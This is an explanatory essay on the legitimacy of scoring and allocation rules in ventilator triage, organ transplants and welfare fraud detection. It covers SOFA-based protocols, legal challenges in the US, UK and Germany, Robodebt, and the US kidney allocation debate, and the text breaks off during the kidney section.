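# Public legitimacy of automated allocation rules in triage, transplants and welfare

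## What are automated allocation rules, and what would make one legitimate?

An allocation rule is a standing procedure for deciding who gets something when there isn't enough for everyone with a claim to it. Hospitals have written such rules for ventilators in case a pandemic leaves them short. Transplant services use them for donated organs, and welfare agencies use them to choose which claims their investigators will check. The familiar rules are simple: serve people in order of arrival, draw lots, or help whoever is in the worst state. Many public bodies now use a formula to score each person instead, and direct the resource where the scores predict the most lives saved, years of life gained or money recovered in total.

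An *aggregative rule* chooses the allocation with the largest expected total of some good. An *automated rule* produces its output from its inputs without a new judgment in each case, so a nurse adding up points on a form can apply one as well as a computer can. The two properties are independent. Software that ranks patients by the date they joined a list is automated but does not maximise any good. A doctor who relies only on experience to give the last bed to whichever patient seems to have most to gain is trying to maximise benefit without automation.

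### One treatment, three patients

Suppose a hospital has one course of a treatment and three patients who need it. Each patient's survival figure is an average for similar patients.

| Patient | Time on the list | Survival without treatment | Survival with treatment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 years | 9 years | 12 years | 3 years |
| Ben | 1 year | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years |
| Cal | 2 months | 3 years | 10 years | 7 years |

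A queue gives the treatment to Ana, who would gain 3 years of life from it. Putting the worst-off first gives it to Ben, who will die soonest without it and would gain 2 years. An aggregative rule that maximises total years of life gives it to Cal, who would gain 7. A lottery gives each of them one chance in three and produces on average (3 + 2 + 7) ÷ 3 = 4 extra years. Compared with the aggregative rule, the lottery therefore produces 3 fewer years of life on average, the queue 4 fewer and putting the worst-off first 5 fewer. Whether those losses are acceptable is a matter for moral philosophy, and some philosophers deny that gains to different people add up in this way at all.

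The rules also differ in how much information they need. A queue needs a date for each patient, and a lottery needs a list of names. Putting the worst-off first needs one forecast per patient, of what will happen without treatment. The aggregative rule needs two, one with treatment and one without, and nobody can check both because each patient either gets the treatment or does not. This is a practical weakness, separate from the ethics. The British Liver Trust, a UK patient charity, tells patients that doctors find success hardest to measure when the goal is benefit from transplant.

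Few real systems use a single rule. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assessed eight simple principles, including all of those above, and concluded that none was enough alone. Even queues, which look neutral, favour people who are well-off, well informed and able to travel quickly. Members of the public also seem to prefer mixtures. Cookson and Dolan, in *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, discuss a study in which small groups chose among four patients and appeared to want need, maximising and equality all to count.

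### Objective, prediction and automation

People who attack or defend a scoring rule are usually talking about its *objective* (the quantity it totals), its *prediction* of who will add to that total, or its *automation* (how little judgment it leaves to the person applying it). Often they are talking about all three at once.

Changing a rule's objective can change who is chosen even when every forecast stays the same. If the hospital counts all the years lived after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused them, Ana ranks first with 12. If it counts only the years gained within the next five, Ana, who would live that long anyway, gains nothing, and Ben and Cal tie at 2. The British health service faced this choice when it designed its national scheme for allocating livers. It considered need, the longest life after transplant, and the largest gain from transplant. The British Liver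 Trust explains that the three could not count equally because "they would each pick a different person".

Medical facts cannot settle which rule to use. Persad and colleagues write that there are no value-free medical criteria for allocation. A doctor can say how long Ben is likely to live, but not how much his two years should weigh against Cal's seven.

Prediction can go wrong while the objective stays fixed. If Cal would in truth live 5 years with treatment and not 10, Cal's gain is 2, and the same life-year rule should have chosen Ana. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 paper on medical AI, separates the two by design. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) sets up a simulated emergency department with 500 patients, 50 slots for diagnostic imaging and 30 monitored beds, and holds the quality of the risk model constant so that only the method of allocation can make a difference. (The model's AUROC is 0.85: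 given one patient who will deteriorate and one who won't, it ranks them correctly 85% of the time.) The value of giving resource *r* to patient *p* is

u(p, r) = w × ΔRisk(p, r)

where ΔRisk is the expected fall in the patient's risk of deteriorating and *w* is a weight for how severe the condition is. The simulation is a conceptual demonstration with invented patients, so it is no guide to any real hospital. But the formula shows where the seam lies. More data can improve ΔRisk. Choosing *w* means deciding how much one kind of harm matters against another.

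A model needs a measurable target, but the thing people care about may not be measurable. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and colleagues found in 2019 that an American health system's algorithm for choosing patients for extra care underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. Its developers had trained it to predict health costs, and Black patients had lower costs than equally sick patients of other races. Most people who describe the case treat it as a *target-construct mismatch*, a gap between what a model predicts and what its users care about. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, raises the possibility that cutting costs was the real goal. Choosing a better proxy would fix a mismatch, but it would not address objections to the goal itself.

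The same chapter classifies forms of automation by what a computer takes over. Programmers may translate a written policy into software, or train a model to copy the decisions that officials used to make. They may also have a model learn from data which features predict some outcome, and base decisions on its predictions. Staff can apply a rule of this last kind by hand, without a computer.

Automation makes decisions consistent, in that two people with the same inputs get the same result, but it leaves out any fact that has no place on the form. The chapter describes a system for deciding who qualified for a state-provided carer, in which one question concerned foot problems. An assessor recorded no foot problems for a person who was an amputee.

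### Where the cases fall

Ventilator triage protocols were mostly paper scores for hospital teams to apply. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found that 26 states had public guidelines by May 2020. Of these, 24 recommended a scoring system, most often the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which measures how badly six organ systems are failing on a scale of 0 to 24. Fifteen recommended a triage committee in each hospital. None of the 26 mentioned a law to enforce the guideline or discussed whether anyone had validated it.

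The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's voluntary *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) aim to save the most lives, counting only survival of the present illness. The treating doctor gathers the data, and a triage officer or committee that never meets the patient assigns a colour. Red, the top priority, goes to patients who will probably recover with a ventilator and probably won't without one. Patients likely to die either way rank at the bottom, and those who don't need a ventilator wait. This ranking uses the gain column of the table above, with chances of survival instead of years. The Task Force considered queues, lotteries and unaided clinical judgment and rejected each as the main method, but kept the lottery for breaking ties. Before the hospital acts on a decision, families may appeal only on procedural or technical grounds.

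The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources During a Public Health Emergency* (2020), a model policy for hospitals, leaves less room for judgment and has a broader objective. A patient gets 1 to 4 points depending on the range their SOFA score falls in, plus 2 if life expectancy is under five years even after recovery, or 4 if death is likely within one. Patients with the lowest totals go first. So a patient with a SOFA score of 7 and perhaps three years to live gets 2 + 2 = 4 points and goes behind a patient with a SOFA score of 10 and no life-limiting condition, who gets 3. The triage officer may not apply any principle from outside the document, and a family contesting the first decision may argue only that the team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tie-breaker. Clinicians still use judgment to assess life expectancy, but there is hardly any room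 for it after the points are assigned.

Differences like these affect a patient's priority. Piscitello and colleagues describe a patient with a SOFA score of 6 who will probably die of another condition within a year. That patient would have had intermediate priority in Pennsylvania but high priority in neighbouring New York, because the two states' guidelines count different factors.

National software calculates the scores used to allocate organs. In the United States, volunteer committees of professionals, recipients and donor families develop the policy, the board of the national transplant network approves it, and programmers write it into a central system. For each organ, that system produces a ranked list of candidates, called a "match run" in *How we match organs* by UNOS, the body whose software does the matching. This is far more automated than triage on paper, but it is not always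 more aggregative. According to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, the kidney system ranks candidates primarily by waiting time, which makes it closer to a queue with medical adjustments than to a rule for maximising life years.

The British liver scheme is the clearest aggregative case in medicine. Since 2018 software has ranked adults across the whole UK list by the *Transplant Benefit Score* (TBS), which is predicted survival over five years with a given liver minus predicted survival without it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the aims as more life years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Doctors keep a *human override*, the power to depart from the rule's output, because they can decline a liver they think unsuitable. The score applies to only about half of donated livers, those from donors who died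 of a brain injury. When a donor's heart has stopped, the nearest transplant centre gets the offer and its doctors choose the recipient.

A fraud score, or *risk score*, is a number estimating how likely a benefit claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. Agencies use it to allocate investigators' scarce time, and claimants, unlike patients on a transplant list, hope not to be selected. The characteristic error is the *false positive*, in which the system flags someone who has done nothing wrong. Whether such a score is aggregative depends on how the agency uses it. Suppose one claim has a 20% chance of a £1,000 overpayment and another has a 5% chance of a £10,000 one. An agency that ranks claims by risk would investigate the first, with an expected recovery of £200. One that maximised the money recovered would choose the second, with an expected recovery of £500.

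Some welfare systems aimed to save money but did not optimise anything in the technical sense. The main example is Robodebt, the Australian government's programme for recovering supposed overpayments of benefits. It automatically compared tax records with the welfare department's records, spread a year's income evenly across the year, and raised debts from the discrepancies. It did not rank people by expected benefit or share out a scarce good. The law magazine LSJ quotes a critic's point that the scheme moved the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient. According to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), the government expected in its budget that the wider package would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the income-matching measure. Robodebt was fully automated, but only its motive was aggregative, so it is not evidence that the public rejects maximising formulas.

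### Two senses of legitimacy

Even when an allocation rule picks the right person, there is still a question of legitimacy: who had the authority to impose it? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two senses of the word. The sociologist Max Weber used it descriptively, calling a regime legitimate when those under it believe in its authority. Philosophers such as John Rawls use it normatively, to ask whether the exercise of power is justified. An allocation rule has *perceived legitimacy* if the people affected accept that an authority has the right to decide in this way, and *normative legitimacy* if the authority does have that right.

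People can accept a rule that isn't legitimate or reject one that is. A person who paid a Robodebt notice on the assumption that the department had checked its sums accepted the department's right to collect, but the department had no such right. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese, as prime minister, quoted the commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". A hospital, by contrast, may adopt a triage protocol lawfully, after open consultation and with published reasons, and still meet a family that rejects it because it led to a parent's death. Their anger is evidence about perceived legitimacy, but it doesn't show that the hospital exceeded its authority.

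Legitimacy is also narrower than justice. Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust, and the same is true of a formula. A patient may think the liver score gives age the wrong weight without denying that the transplant service is the right body to set the score.

Philosophers disagree about whether a decision's legitimacy comes from the procedure behind it or the values it realises. For government algorithms, *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer, 2022) divides legitimacy into input, throughput and output, which roughly mean whether citizens had a say, whether the process is open and accountable, and whether the results are good. In health care, the best-known procedural test is Norman Daniels and James Sabin's *accountability for reasonableness*, which requires that the reasons for a decision be public and relevant, that people can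 appeal, and that these conditions are enforced. Disputes about a rule's objective roughly correspond to input, those about automation to throughput, and those about prediction to output.

Researchers can measure perceived legitimacy. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Martin and Waldman (2022) used vignettes, short invented cases whose details vary from one respondent to the next, to test how much acceptance depends on the type of decision, the governance around it, the data and the errors. Surveys of this kind record what people say about a rule that has never been applied to them. When a rule is in force, researchers can also observe what people do.

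The mildest sign of resistance is a complaint. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups responding to the official review of the liver scheme asked for peer review of the algorithm, a published version the public could follow, and a fresh look at the weight it gives to age, but they wanted the scheme to continue under monitoring. Lawsuits go further, since they make the authority defend the rule before a judge. Press investigations can reveal to people that a score was behind their treatment. Hospitals and clinicians can also refuse to take part, by ignoring a voluntary guideline or declining to apply it. The last sign is the authority withdrawing the rule, though it may do so because the rule costs too much or because its lawyers are worried.

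All of these undercount opposition, because people have to know a rule exists to complain about it and need money or help to sue. A rule's survival doesn't show consent either. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the Australian financial regulator APRA, Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019.

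## Why did ventilator triage protocols meet protest and legal challenge?

People objected to ventilator protocols for Covid-19 even though hospitals hardly ever applied them. Anyone with a long-term illness could read a published protocol, add up their own points and see roughly where a hospital would rank them. During 2020, disability organisations complained to the US government about several states' rules, lawyers in England threatened to sue over a scale for measuring frailty, and a group of disabled and chronically ill Germans asked their Constitutional Court to make parliament act.

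Most of the American rules are based on the SOFA score, which rates the lungs, liver, brain, kidneys, blood clotting and blood pressure from 0 for normal to 4 for worst and adds the ratings with equal weight. A patient whose lungs have failed but who is otherwise well therefore scores at most 4, while one with three systems in the worst state scores at least 12. Intensive care doctors devised SOFA in the 1990s to describe how ill patients were, but triage rules turn that description into a forecast by dividing the scale into bands.

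### New York's three steps

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law adapted the method in its 2015 influenza pandemic guidelines from Ontario's 2006 plan. It held 13 focus groups around the state before finalizing the text.

A hospital following the guidelines first excludes patients who would die almost immediately even with full treatment. The exclusions are certain kinds of cardiac arrest, irreversible low blood pressure, brain injury so severe that the patient does not move in response to pain, burns that leave at most a 10% chance of survival, and any other condition with the same outlook. The 2007 draft also excluded people on kidney dialysis and people with advanced cancer and a poor prognosis. The Task Force dropped dialysis because it does not predict imminent death, and dropped cancer because doctors could interpret "poor prognosis" in too many ways.

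Everyone else gets a colour from their SOFA score, and the hospital scores them again after 48 and 120 hours on the ventilator.

| Colour | On arrival | After 48 hours | After 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (highest priority) | 7 or less, or only one organ failing | 11 or less, and lower than on arrival | 7 or less, and down by at least 3 |
| Yellow (next) | 8 to 11 | 7 or less, no change | 7 or less, down by 1 or 2 |
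| Blue (no ventilator while others need it) | Over 11, or on the exclusion list | Over 11, or 8 to 11 with no change | Over 11, or 7 or less with no change |

Patients who pass the 120-hour test are tested again every 48 hours. A hospital takes a ventilator away only if a patient with higher priority is waiting for it. It takes from blue patients before yellow ones, never from red ones, and draws lots between patients of the same colour. The triage officer may not compare two patients of the same colour to see who is doing worse. The Task Force thought that if one patient's treatment depended on how another patient was doing, doctors could no longer act for their own patients, and it warned of "a war of all against all".

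A patient who arrives with failed lungs, some kidney damage and a score of 6 is classed as red and gets a ventilator. If the score is still 6 at 48 hours, the patient is classed as yellow. If it is still 6 at 120 hours, the patient is classed as blue and can lose the ventilator in a lottery. The rule counts the lack of improvement against the patient, even though they are no sicker than on the first day.

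### Pittsburgh's extra points

The University of Pittsburgh's model policy excludes nobody. The 3 April 2020 version gives patients 1 point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 points for 6 to 8, 3 points for 9 to 11 and 4 points for 12 or more. Patients with a short life expectancy get another 2 or 4 points, and those with the lowest totals go first. Twice a day, hospital leaders decide how far down the list their supplies will go.

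Two patients show how the extra points change the order.

| | SOFA score | Outlook after recovery | New York | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee | 5 | Likely to die of another illness within a year | Red | 1 + 4 = 5 points |
| Evan | 11 | No life-limiting illness | Yellow | 3 + 0 = 3 points |

By the measure both rules use, Dee is more likely to leave hospital alive, and New York's rule would put Dee first. Pittsburgh's would put Evan first because Evan, though less likely to survive this month, may live for decades after recovering. The Pittsburgh policy counts those years very roughly, since a person with six years left and a person with sixty both get no extra points.

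In closer cases, the result can depend on whether a hospital ranks patients by points or by group. A patient with a SOFA score of 5 and perhaps four years to live gets 3 points, while a patient with a SOFA score of 8 and no other illness gets 2 and goes first. But the University of Pittsburgh also lets hospitals sort patients into three broad groups, and totals of 1 to 3 all fall in the top one, so these two patients would tie. The hospital then breaks the tie by age band (12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75, over 75), favouring the younger patient, and may also favour essential health workers. It compares points only if the patients are still tied.

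### The American complaints

US federal law bars public bodies, and hospitals that take federal money, from discriminating against disabled people. Complaints were already arriving by 28 March 2020, when the civil rights office of the US health department issued a bulletin to ensure that institutions did not deny care because of disability or advanced age (Han and Koch, 2020, *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*).

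Rules that excluded people by diagnosis were the easiest targets. Alabama's criteria, which dated from 2010, allegedly discriminated against people with intellectual disabilities and set strict age limits. The state withdrew them, and on 8 April the civil rights office announced that it had resolved the case. *No protocol and no liability* (Caraccio, White and Jotwani, 2020) reports that Tennessee, Utah and a regional guideline in Texas all excluded people with advanced, untreatable neuromuscular disease who needed help with daily activities or used a ventilator permanently, and that Louisiana, Utah and the Texan guideline excluded people with severe dementia. Some of these conditions make pneumonia harder to survive, but needing help to get dressed describes how someone lives, and excluding people for it comes very close to judging whether their lives are worth saving.

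Pennsylvania and Tennessee also settled with the civil rights office by revising their rules. Pennsylvania stopped automatically lowering patients' priority for particular conditions. Tennessee dropped its categorical exclusions, told hospitals not to take away ventilators that patients had brought from home, and allowed doctors to adjust SOFA scores when a patient's disability would distort them.

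These settlements kept scoring but changed what a score could include. The Pittsburgh framework was changing in the same way. Its original version listed conditions that counted against a patient, such as moderate dementia, heart failure or kidney failure. By 3 April, on the advice of disability rights experts, the University of Pittsburgh had removed the list so that doctors would assess each patient individually. The framework changed again later that month over concerns that it broke anti-discrimination law. Massachusetts published guidance based on similar ideas in April and revised it within weeks, after disability and racial justice advocates objected that it would give chronically ill patients lower priority.

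A list of diagnoses is crude, but two hospitals will apply it in much the same way. With individual assessment, a doctor who may have met the patient an hour earlier has to guess whether they have five years left, the kind of judgment that a protocol is meant to take away from doctors under pressure. Colorado, which based its guidance on the same framework, resorted to named diagnoses to make it workable.

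Disability Rights New York, an advocacy group, made a complaint about New York's ventilator guidelines even though their exclusion list named no disability. It argued that hospitals would too readily class disabled people as beyond help unless the state told them to guard against bias. It objected in particular to giving people with chronic disabilities the same tests as everyone else. Caraccio and colleagues made a similar point about hospitals' own protocols, citing a survey in which 38.5% of protocols counted how much care a patient would need and only 26.9% ruled out disability as a basis for decisions.

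The problem is clearest for people who always use a ventilator. The Task Force knew of about 1,900 machines in nursing homes and chronic care facilities, and considered including their users in triage. It accepted that this might save more lives in total but rejected the idea because it "makes victims of the disabled". However, a long-term user who came to hospital with an infection would still be scored like any other patient. Their lungs alone could add 4 points, and another 4 from other organs would move them from red to yellow. They would also have to show improvement at 48 hours, even though their lungs would not improve. The Task Force admitted that some people might stay away from hospital for fear of losing their ventilators. One member, Paul Edelson, recorded his concern about the policy. Another, Adrienne Asch, would have preferred a lottery for everybody, since a random choice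 cannot be based on improper factors.

Secrecy made all this worse. New York had consulted the public and published its reasons, which is more than most states did. But as hospitals filled up in spring 2020, Governor Andrew Cuomo said "there's no protocol", and a health department spokesperson said that the state had no guidelines, as Caraccio and colleagues report. On 2 April the state gave hospitals and their staff broad legal immunity that expressly covered decisions resulting from shortages. Hospitals made their own arrangements. Catholic Health, a hospital system, adapted the state's guidelines into a protocol, *Considerations for Allocating Medical Resources during Covid-19* (2020), which is marked "Not for Public Distribution". A patient in one of its hospitals could not have challenged the rule, or even found out what it was. Caraccio and colleagues wanted the state to issue a fair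 protocol under its own name.

### Britain's frailty scale

In England, the dispute lasted five days. On 20 March 2020 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidance for the health service, advised hospitals to assess every adult admitted on the Clinical Frailty Scale. The scale runs from 1, very fit, to 9, terminally ill, and most scores in between depend on how much help a person needs. Someone who can't shop or manage the house alone scores about 6, and someone who depends on others for personal care scores 7. Doctors were to consider whether intensive care was appropriate for patients who scored 5 or above.

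Researchers had developed the Clinical Frailty Scale for older people. In an 85-year-old, needing help with washing usually means that the body is wearing out, and such patients do badly in intensive care. A healthy 30-year-old with a learning disability who needed the same help would get the same score, even though the need wasn't a sign of physical decline. Disability charities protested and lawyers threatened a judicial review. On 25 March 2020 NICE amended its guidance, telling doctors not to use the scale for younger people or for anyone with a stable long-term disability, a learning disability or autism, and to assess them individually.

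NICE wanted to know who would survive intensive care, but the scale it used measured something else for some patients, a target-construct mismatch. The objectors could accept the aim of giving intensive care to people who could benefit from it, and NICE could keep that aim, which helps explain why the argument ended so quickly.

### Do the scores predict who will die?

SOFA is harder to repair than a misapplied frailty scale, because the argument for using it is that it forecasts survival. In *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) applied New York's rule and the original Pittsburgh framework to 40,439 admissions of ventilated patients to American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015. They then compared the results with the patients' actual outcomes.

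New York's rule put 8.9% of admissions in the lowest priority group, and the Pittsburgh framework put 4.3% there. Only 655 admissions, or 1.6%, were in both groups. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 3,612 admissions that New York's rule would have put last, the Pittsburgh framework would have put 1,434 in its top group. *Clarification of Triage Scoring Criteria* (2021), a correction to the study, adds that the version of the Pittsburgh framework tested contained only two of its four parts, so the results don't describe the whole framework.

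The New York and Pittsburgh rules were bound to disagree somewhat because they have different aims. It is harder to excuse that 39% of the patients New York would have put last left hospital alive, as did 56% of those the Pittsburgh criteria would have put last. The scores were also unstable. When Wunsch and colleagues used each patient's worst readings from the first day instead of the earliest ones, 60% of the scores changed, and 18.6% moved by 2 points or more. They also had to decide how to treat a score of exactly 7, because New York's published charts gave it no colour.

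A triage rule can turn away people who would have lived and still save more lives overall if the ventilators go to people with better odds. The gain depends on how much the two groups' odds of survival differ, and for Covid-19 patients the difference was small. The 2020 column below comes from *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline During the Spring 2020* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a study of one hospital system at the height of the surge.

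| New York colour on arrival | Survived, mixed illnesses, 2014–15 | Survived, spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 83% | 40% |
| Yellow | 67% | 31% |
| Blue | 39% | 22% |

The colours sorted the earlier patients fairly well. Among the 2020 patients, only the difference between red and blue was statistically significant, and just 49 patients were blue. *Performance of crisis standards of care guidelines*, a study of 2,272 ventilated Covid-19 patients, likewise found that three triage algorithms were only modestly accurate at distinguishing patients who died within 28 days from those who survived. Adding other illnesses to SOFA improved accuracy slightly.

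Walsh and colleagues simulated New York's full rule, including withdrawals, on the 674 patients who were on ventilators during the 15 days when demand exceeded 95% of the hospital system's normal supply. They ran the simulation 10,000 times because the rule relies on lotteries. On average, 164 patients went without a ventilator, 154 of them because the hospital had withdrawn it after a trial. About 73 of the 164 (44%) had survived in reality, while about 53 (35%) of the patients who received the reallocated ventilators survived. The rule was written to save the most lives, but it would have led to about 20 more deaths. The difference in survival rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.06), and the simulation covers a single hospital system and assumes that everyone who loses a ventilator dies. Still, the results give no evidence that the rule would have saved lives on balance.

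The timing of the ventilator trials explains much of the problem. Covid-19 patients typically needed a ventilator for 10 to 14 days, but the Task Force had designed its 48-hour and 120-hour tests with influenza in mind. *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed* (Walsh, Pradhan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, applied the tests to 884 Covid-19 patients as if another patient were always waiting for the ventilator. Only 65 of the roughly 360 patients who actually survived would have kept their ventilators throughout. Moving the first test from day 2 to day 5 raised the number of simulated survivors by 49%. These figures overstate the likely effect, because the real rule leaves ventilators in place when nobody else needs them, but they show that the tests fitted Covid-19 badly.

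In the 2023 study, Walsh and colleagues also tested a change to the rule, splitting the blue group by current SOFA score so that the sickest patients lost their ventilators first. Among patients who lost ventilators, the share who would have survived had they kept them fell from 44% to 25%, so the rule now mostly chose people who would have died anyway. But the change ranks patients within a colour, which the Task Force had forbidden on principle to avoid making patients compete with each other. That ban was one reason the original rule performed badly.

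### Race and the kidney points

Some doctors protested that using SOFA scores would give Black patients lower priority for ventilators. They could have meant that more Black patients would be placed in the lowest-priority group, or that the score overestimates their risk of dying, and these claims need different evidence.

Studies disagree on whether triage rules put a disproportionate share of Black patients in the lowest-priority group. Wunsch and colleagues found no real difference under New York's rule, with Black patients making up 12.8% of the admissions examined and 12.4% of those ranked last, though both rules they studied put slightly more non-white patients overall in the bottom group. The New York simulations found no significant disparity by race either. But CIDRAP's *Twice as many Black COVID patients deemed lowest priority* reports a modelling study in which an intensive care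 scoring system put Black patients in the lowest group at twice the rate of other patients.

A group with more untreated illness may arrive sicker and score worse without any error in the score. Testing for error means checking whether people with the same score have the same chance of dying, whatever their group. Ashana and colleagues (2021), in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, did this at 27 American hospitals and found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. Roughly one Black patient in ten wrongly missed the highest priority. The error shrank when the researchers left out creatinine, the blood test used for the kidney points. *Performance of crisis standards of care guidelines* found that the algorithm that also counted other illnesses made slightly worse predictions for Black patients.

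SOFA's use of creatinine links this complaint to the one about disability. The score does not distinguish recent from long-standing kidney failure. A person who is stable on dialysis can therefore arrive at hospital with 4 points for the kidneys, just as a permanent ventilator user can arrive with 4 for the lungs, and in both cases the points are of little use in predicting whether the patient will survive this illness. Black Americans are three times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure, according to figures that Caraccio and colleagues cite, so a flaw that affects dialysis patients also affects Black patients as a group.

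### The case for having a protocol

New York's Task Force defended its rule by comparing it with the alternatives. A queue favours the well-off. Leaving the choice to the bedside doctor makes the decision depend on who is on duty, and requires that doctor to abandon one of their own patients. Han and Koch note that overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy were already choosing patients by age and health in March 2020. A score at least gives the same result for the same readings, and a family or a court can check it afterwards. The Task Force knew that studies from the 2009 influenza pandemic had cast doubt on SOFA's forecasts for individuals, but decided to keep it until a better tool was available.

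Consistency is a good reason to have some rule but a weaker reason to have this one, because the number it relies on changes with the hour of the blood test. Han and Koch, who had both worked on the guidelines, conceded some details. They advised against applying the 48-hour and 120-hour tests strictly to Covid-19 patients, and suggested that New York reconsider whether it needed an exclusion list.

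There is also little real experience to compare with the simulations. Han and Koch wrote that, by July 2020, no state or hospital had officially needed SOFA to allocate ventilators during the pandemic. The one documented case of ventilator rationing under New York's guidelines in the city's first wave depended on the exclusion list, according to Walsh and colleagues. Alaska and Idaho later activated *crisis standards of care*, the official rules for treating patients when there is not enough for all, and these allowed ventilator rationing. A Massachusetts hospital scored its patients in preparation, but its supplies did not run out. The closest thing to a field test came before Covid-19, when Bellevue Hospital in New York expected to lose power during Superstorm Sandy in 2012. A committee adapted Ontario's plan to choose the six intensive care patients who would get electricity from a backup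 generator.

Because the plans were not in use, the protests of 2020 are evidence about what people would accept in advance, but only weak evidence about how families would have reacted to actual decisions. This also helps explain why officials gave way so readily, since a state gave up very little by removing a criterion from an unused plan.

### Who may write the rule? Germany's two rulings

In Germany the dispute became one about who had the authority to set triage rules. In spring 2020 the professional association of intensive care doctors recommended choosing patients by their chances of surviving treatment, and listed other illnesses and frailty among the signs of poor chances. No law covered these decisions, and disabled and chronically ill people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had left them unprotected.

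Germany's Federal Constitutional Court agreed with the complainants in December 2021. The constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of disability, and the Court held that parliament had breached its duty to protect disabled people by making no provision for triage. The Court did not object to choosing patients by their chance of surviving the current illness, but it was concerned that rushed doctors would treat disability itself as a sign of poor odds, and that recommendations from a professional body were not enough to prevent this. It left the choice of safeguards to parliament.

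In November 2022, parliament passed a law that allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current, short-term probability of survival. They could not consider disability, age, frailty, quality of life or long-term life expectancy, and could consider other illnesses only if these greatly reduced the chance of surviving the present one. The law required experienced specialists to agree on each decision and banned taking treatment from one patient to give it to another. It would have prohibited Pittsburgh's extra points. It would also have prohibited New York's third step, which accounted for nearly all the rationing in the 2023 simulation.

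Emergency and intensive care physicians then challenged the law in court. They argued that it interfered with their freedom to practise their profession, and that the ban on withdrawal would force them to let patients die whom they could have saved. In a decision of September 2025, published that November, the Court struck down the triage rules. It held that the rules restricted professional freedom and that the federal parliament had no power to impose them. Parliament's authority over infectious disease covers measures to fight the disease, but the power to regulate how treatment is allocated once hospitals are full belongs to the sixteen federal states. The Court did not settle whether a legislature with the proper authority could ban withdrawal, and it left the 2021 duty to protect disabled patients in place.

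## Why did the United States decide not to allocate kidneys by life years gained?

In 2007, American transplant planners showed patients a draft rule that would give each donated kidney to whoever stood to gain the most years of life from it. Patients objected, and the rule that took effect in 2014 still allocates kidneys mostly by waiting time. Germany's intensive care doctors, by contrast, heard from disabled patients only after writing their triage recommendations.

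People whose kidneys have failed can live on dialysis, in which a machine cleans their blood, but they usually live longer with a transplant. The American waiting list had 92,696 people on it in July 2012, and surgeons were transplanting only about 11,000 kidneys a year from deceased donors. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which works under a federal contract, writes the rules for allocating these kidneys.

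### The old queue

The network's first rules favoured patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's, because patients and kidneys survived poorly without a close match. As anti-rejection drugs improved, the network kept reducing the priority for matching. Waiting time gradually became the most important factor, though the network had not originally planned a queue.

OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) accepted that people might see allocation by waiting time as "fair", but objected that it ignores that some patients cannot survive a long wait. It also ignores how long a kidney will last. One that might work for decades could go to a patient likely to die within a few years, while a 25-year-old could get one that would soon fail and put them back on the list. The network already used forecasts of who would die to allocate livers and lungs.

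The queue also counted waiting time unequally. An adult's waiting time began only when a hospital put them on the list, so a patient whose doctor referred them late got no credit for years already spent on dialysis.

### How LYFT would have worked

The network's board ordered a full review in 2003, and the next year told the reviewers to consider allocating kidneys by the net gain in survival. The result was *life years from transplant* (LYFT), the extra years a patient is predicted to live with a given organ rather than without it:

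LYFT = expected years of life with this kidney − expected years of life on dialysis

The answer depends on the kidney as well as the patient. In this example, the years are invented.

| Patient | Years on dialysis | Years with a long-lasting kidney | Gain | Years with a short-lasting kidney | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay, 54, no diabetes, not yet on dialysis | 9 | 18 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Gil, 40, diabetes, on dialysis for three years | 5 | 16 | 11 | 10 | 5 |

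The long-lasting kidney goes to Gil and the short-lasting one to Fay. Neither has a fixed place in line, because their order depends on which kidney becomes available next.

Younger patients usually have more years to gain, so allocation by life years from transplant (LYFT) would have moved kidneys from older people to younger ones. In the talk *Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023), David Robinson, who wrote a book of the same title about the kidney reform, described a public forum in Dallas in February 2007 where analysts showed several hundred people a chart of who would gain and who would lose. The share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7% to 23%, and the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

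One of the speakers in Dallas was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. Grawe ran marathons, had seen doctors regularly for decades, and was close to needing dialysis. He argued that LYFT would punish him for keeping his kidneys working, since he would have had a much better chance of a transplant if they had failed when he was younger.

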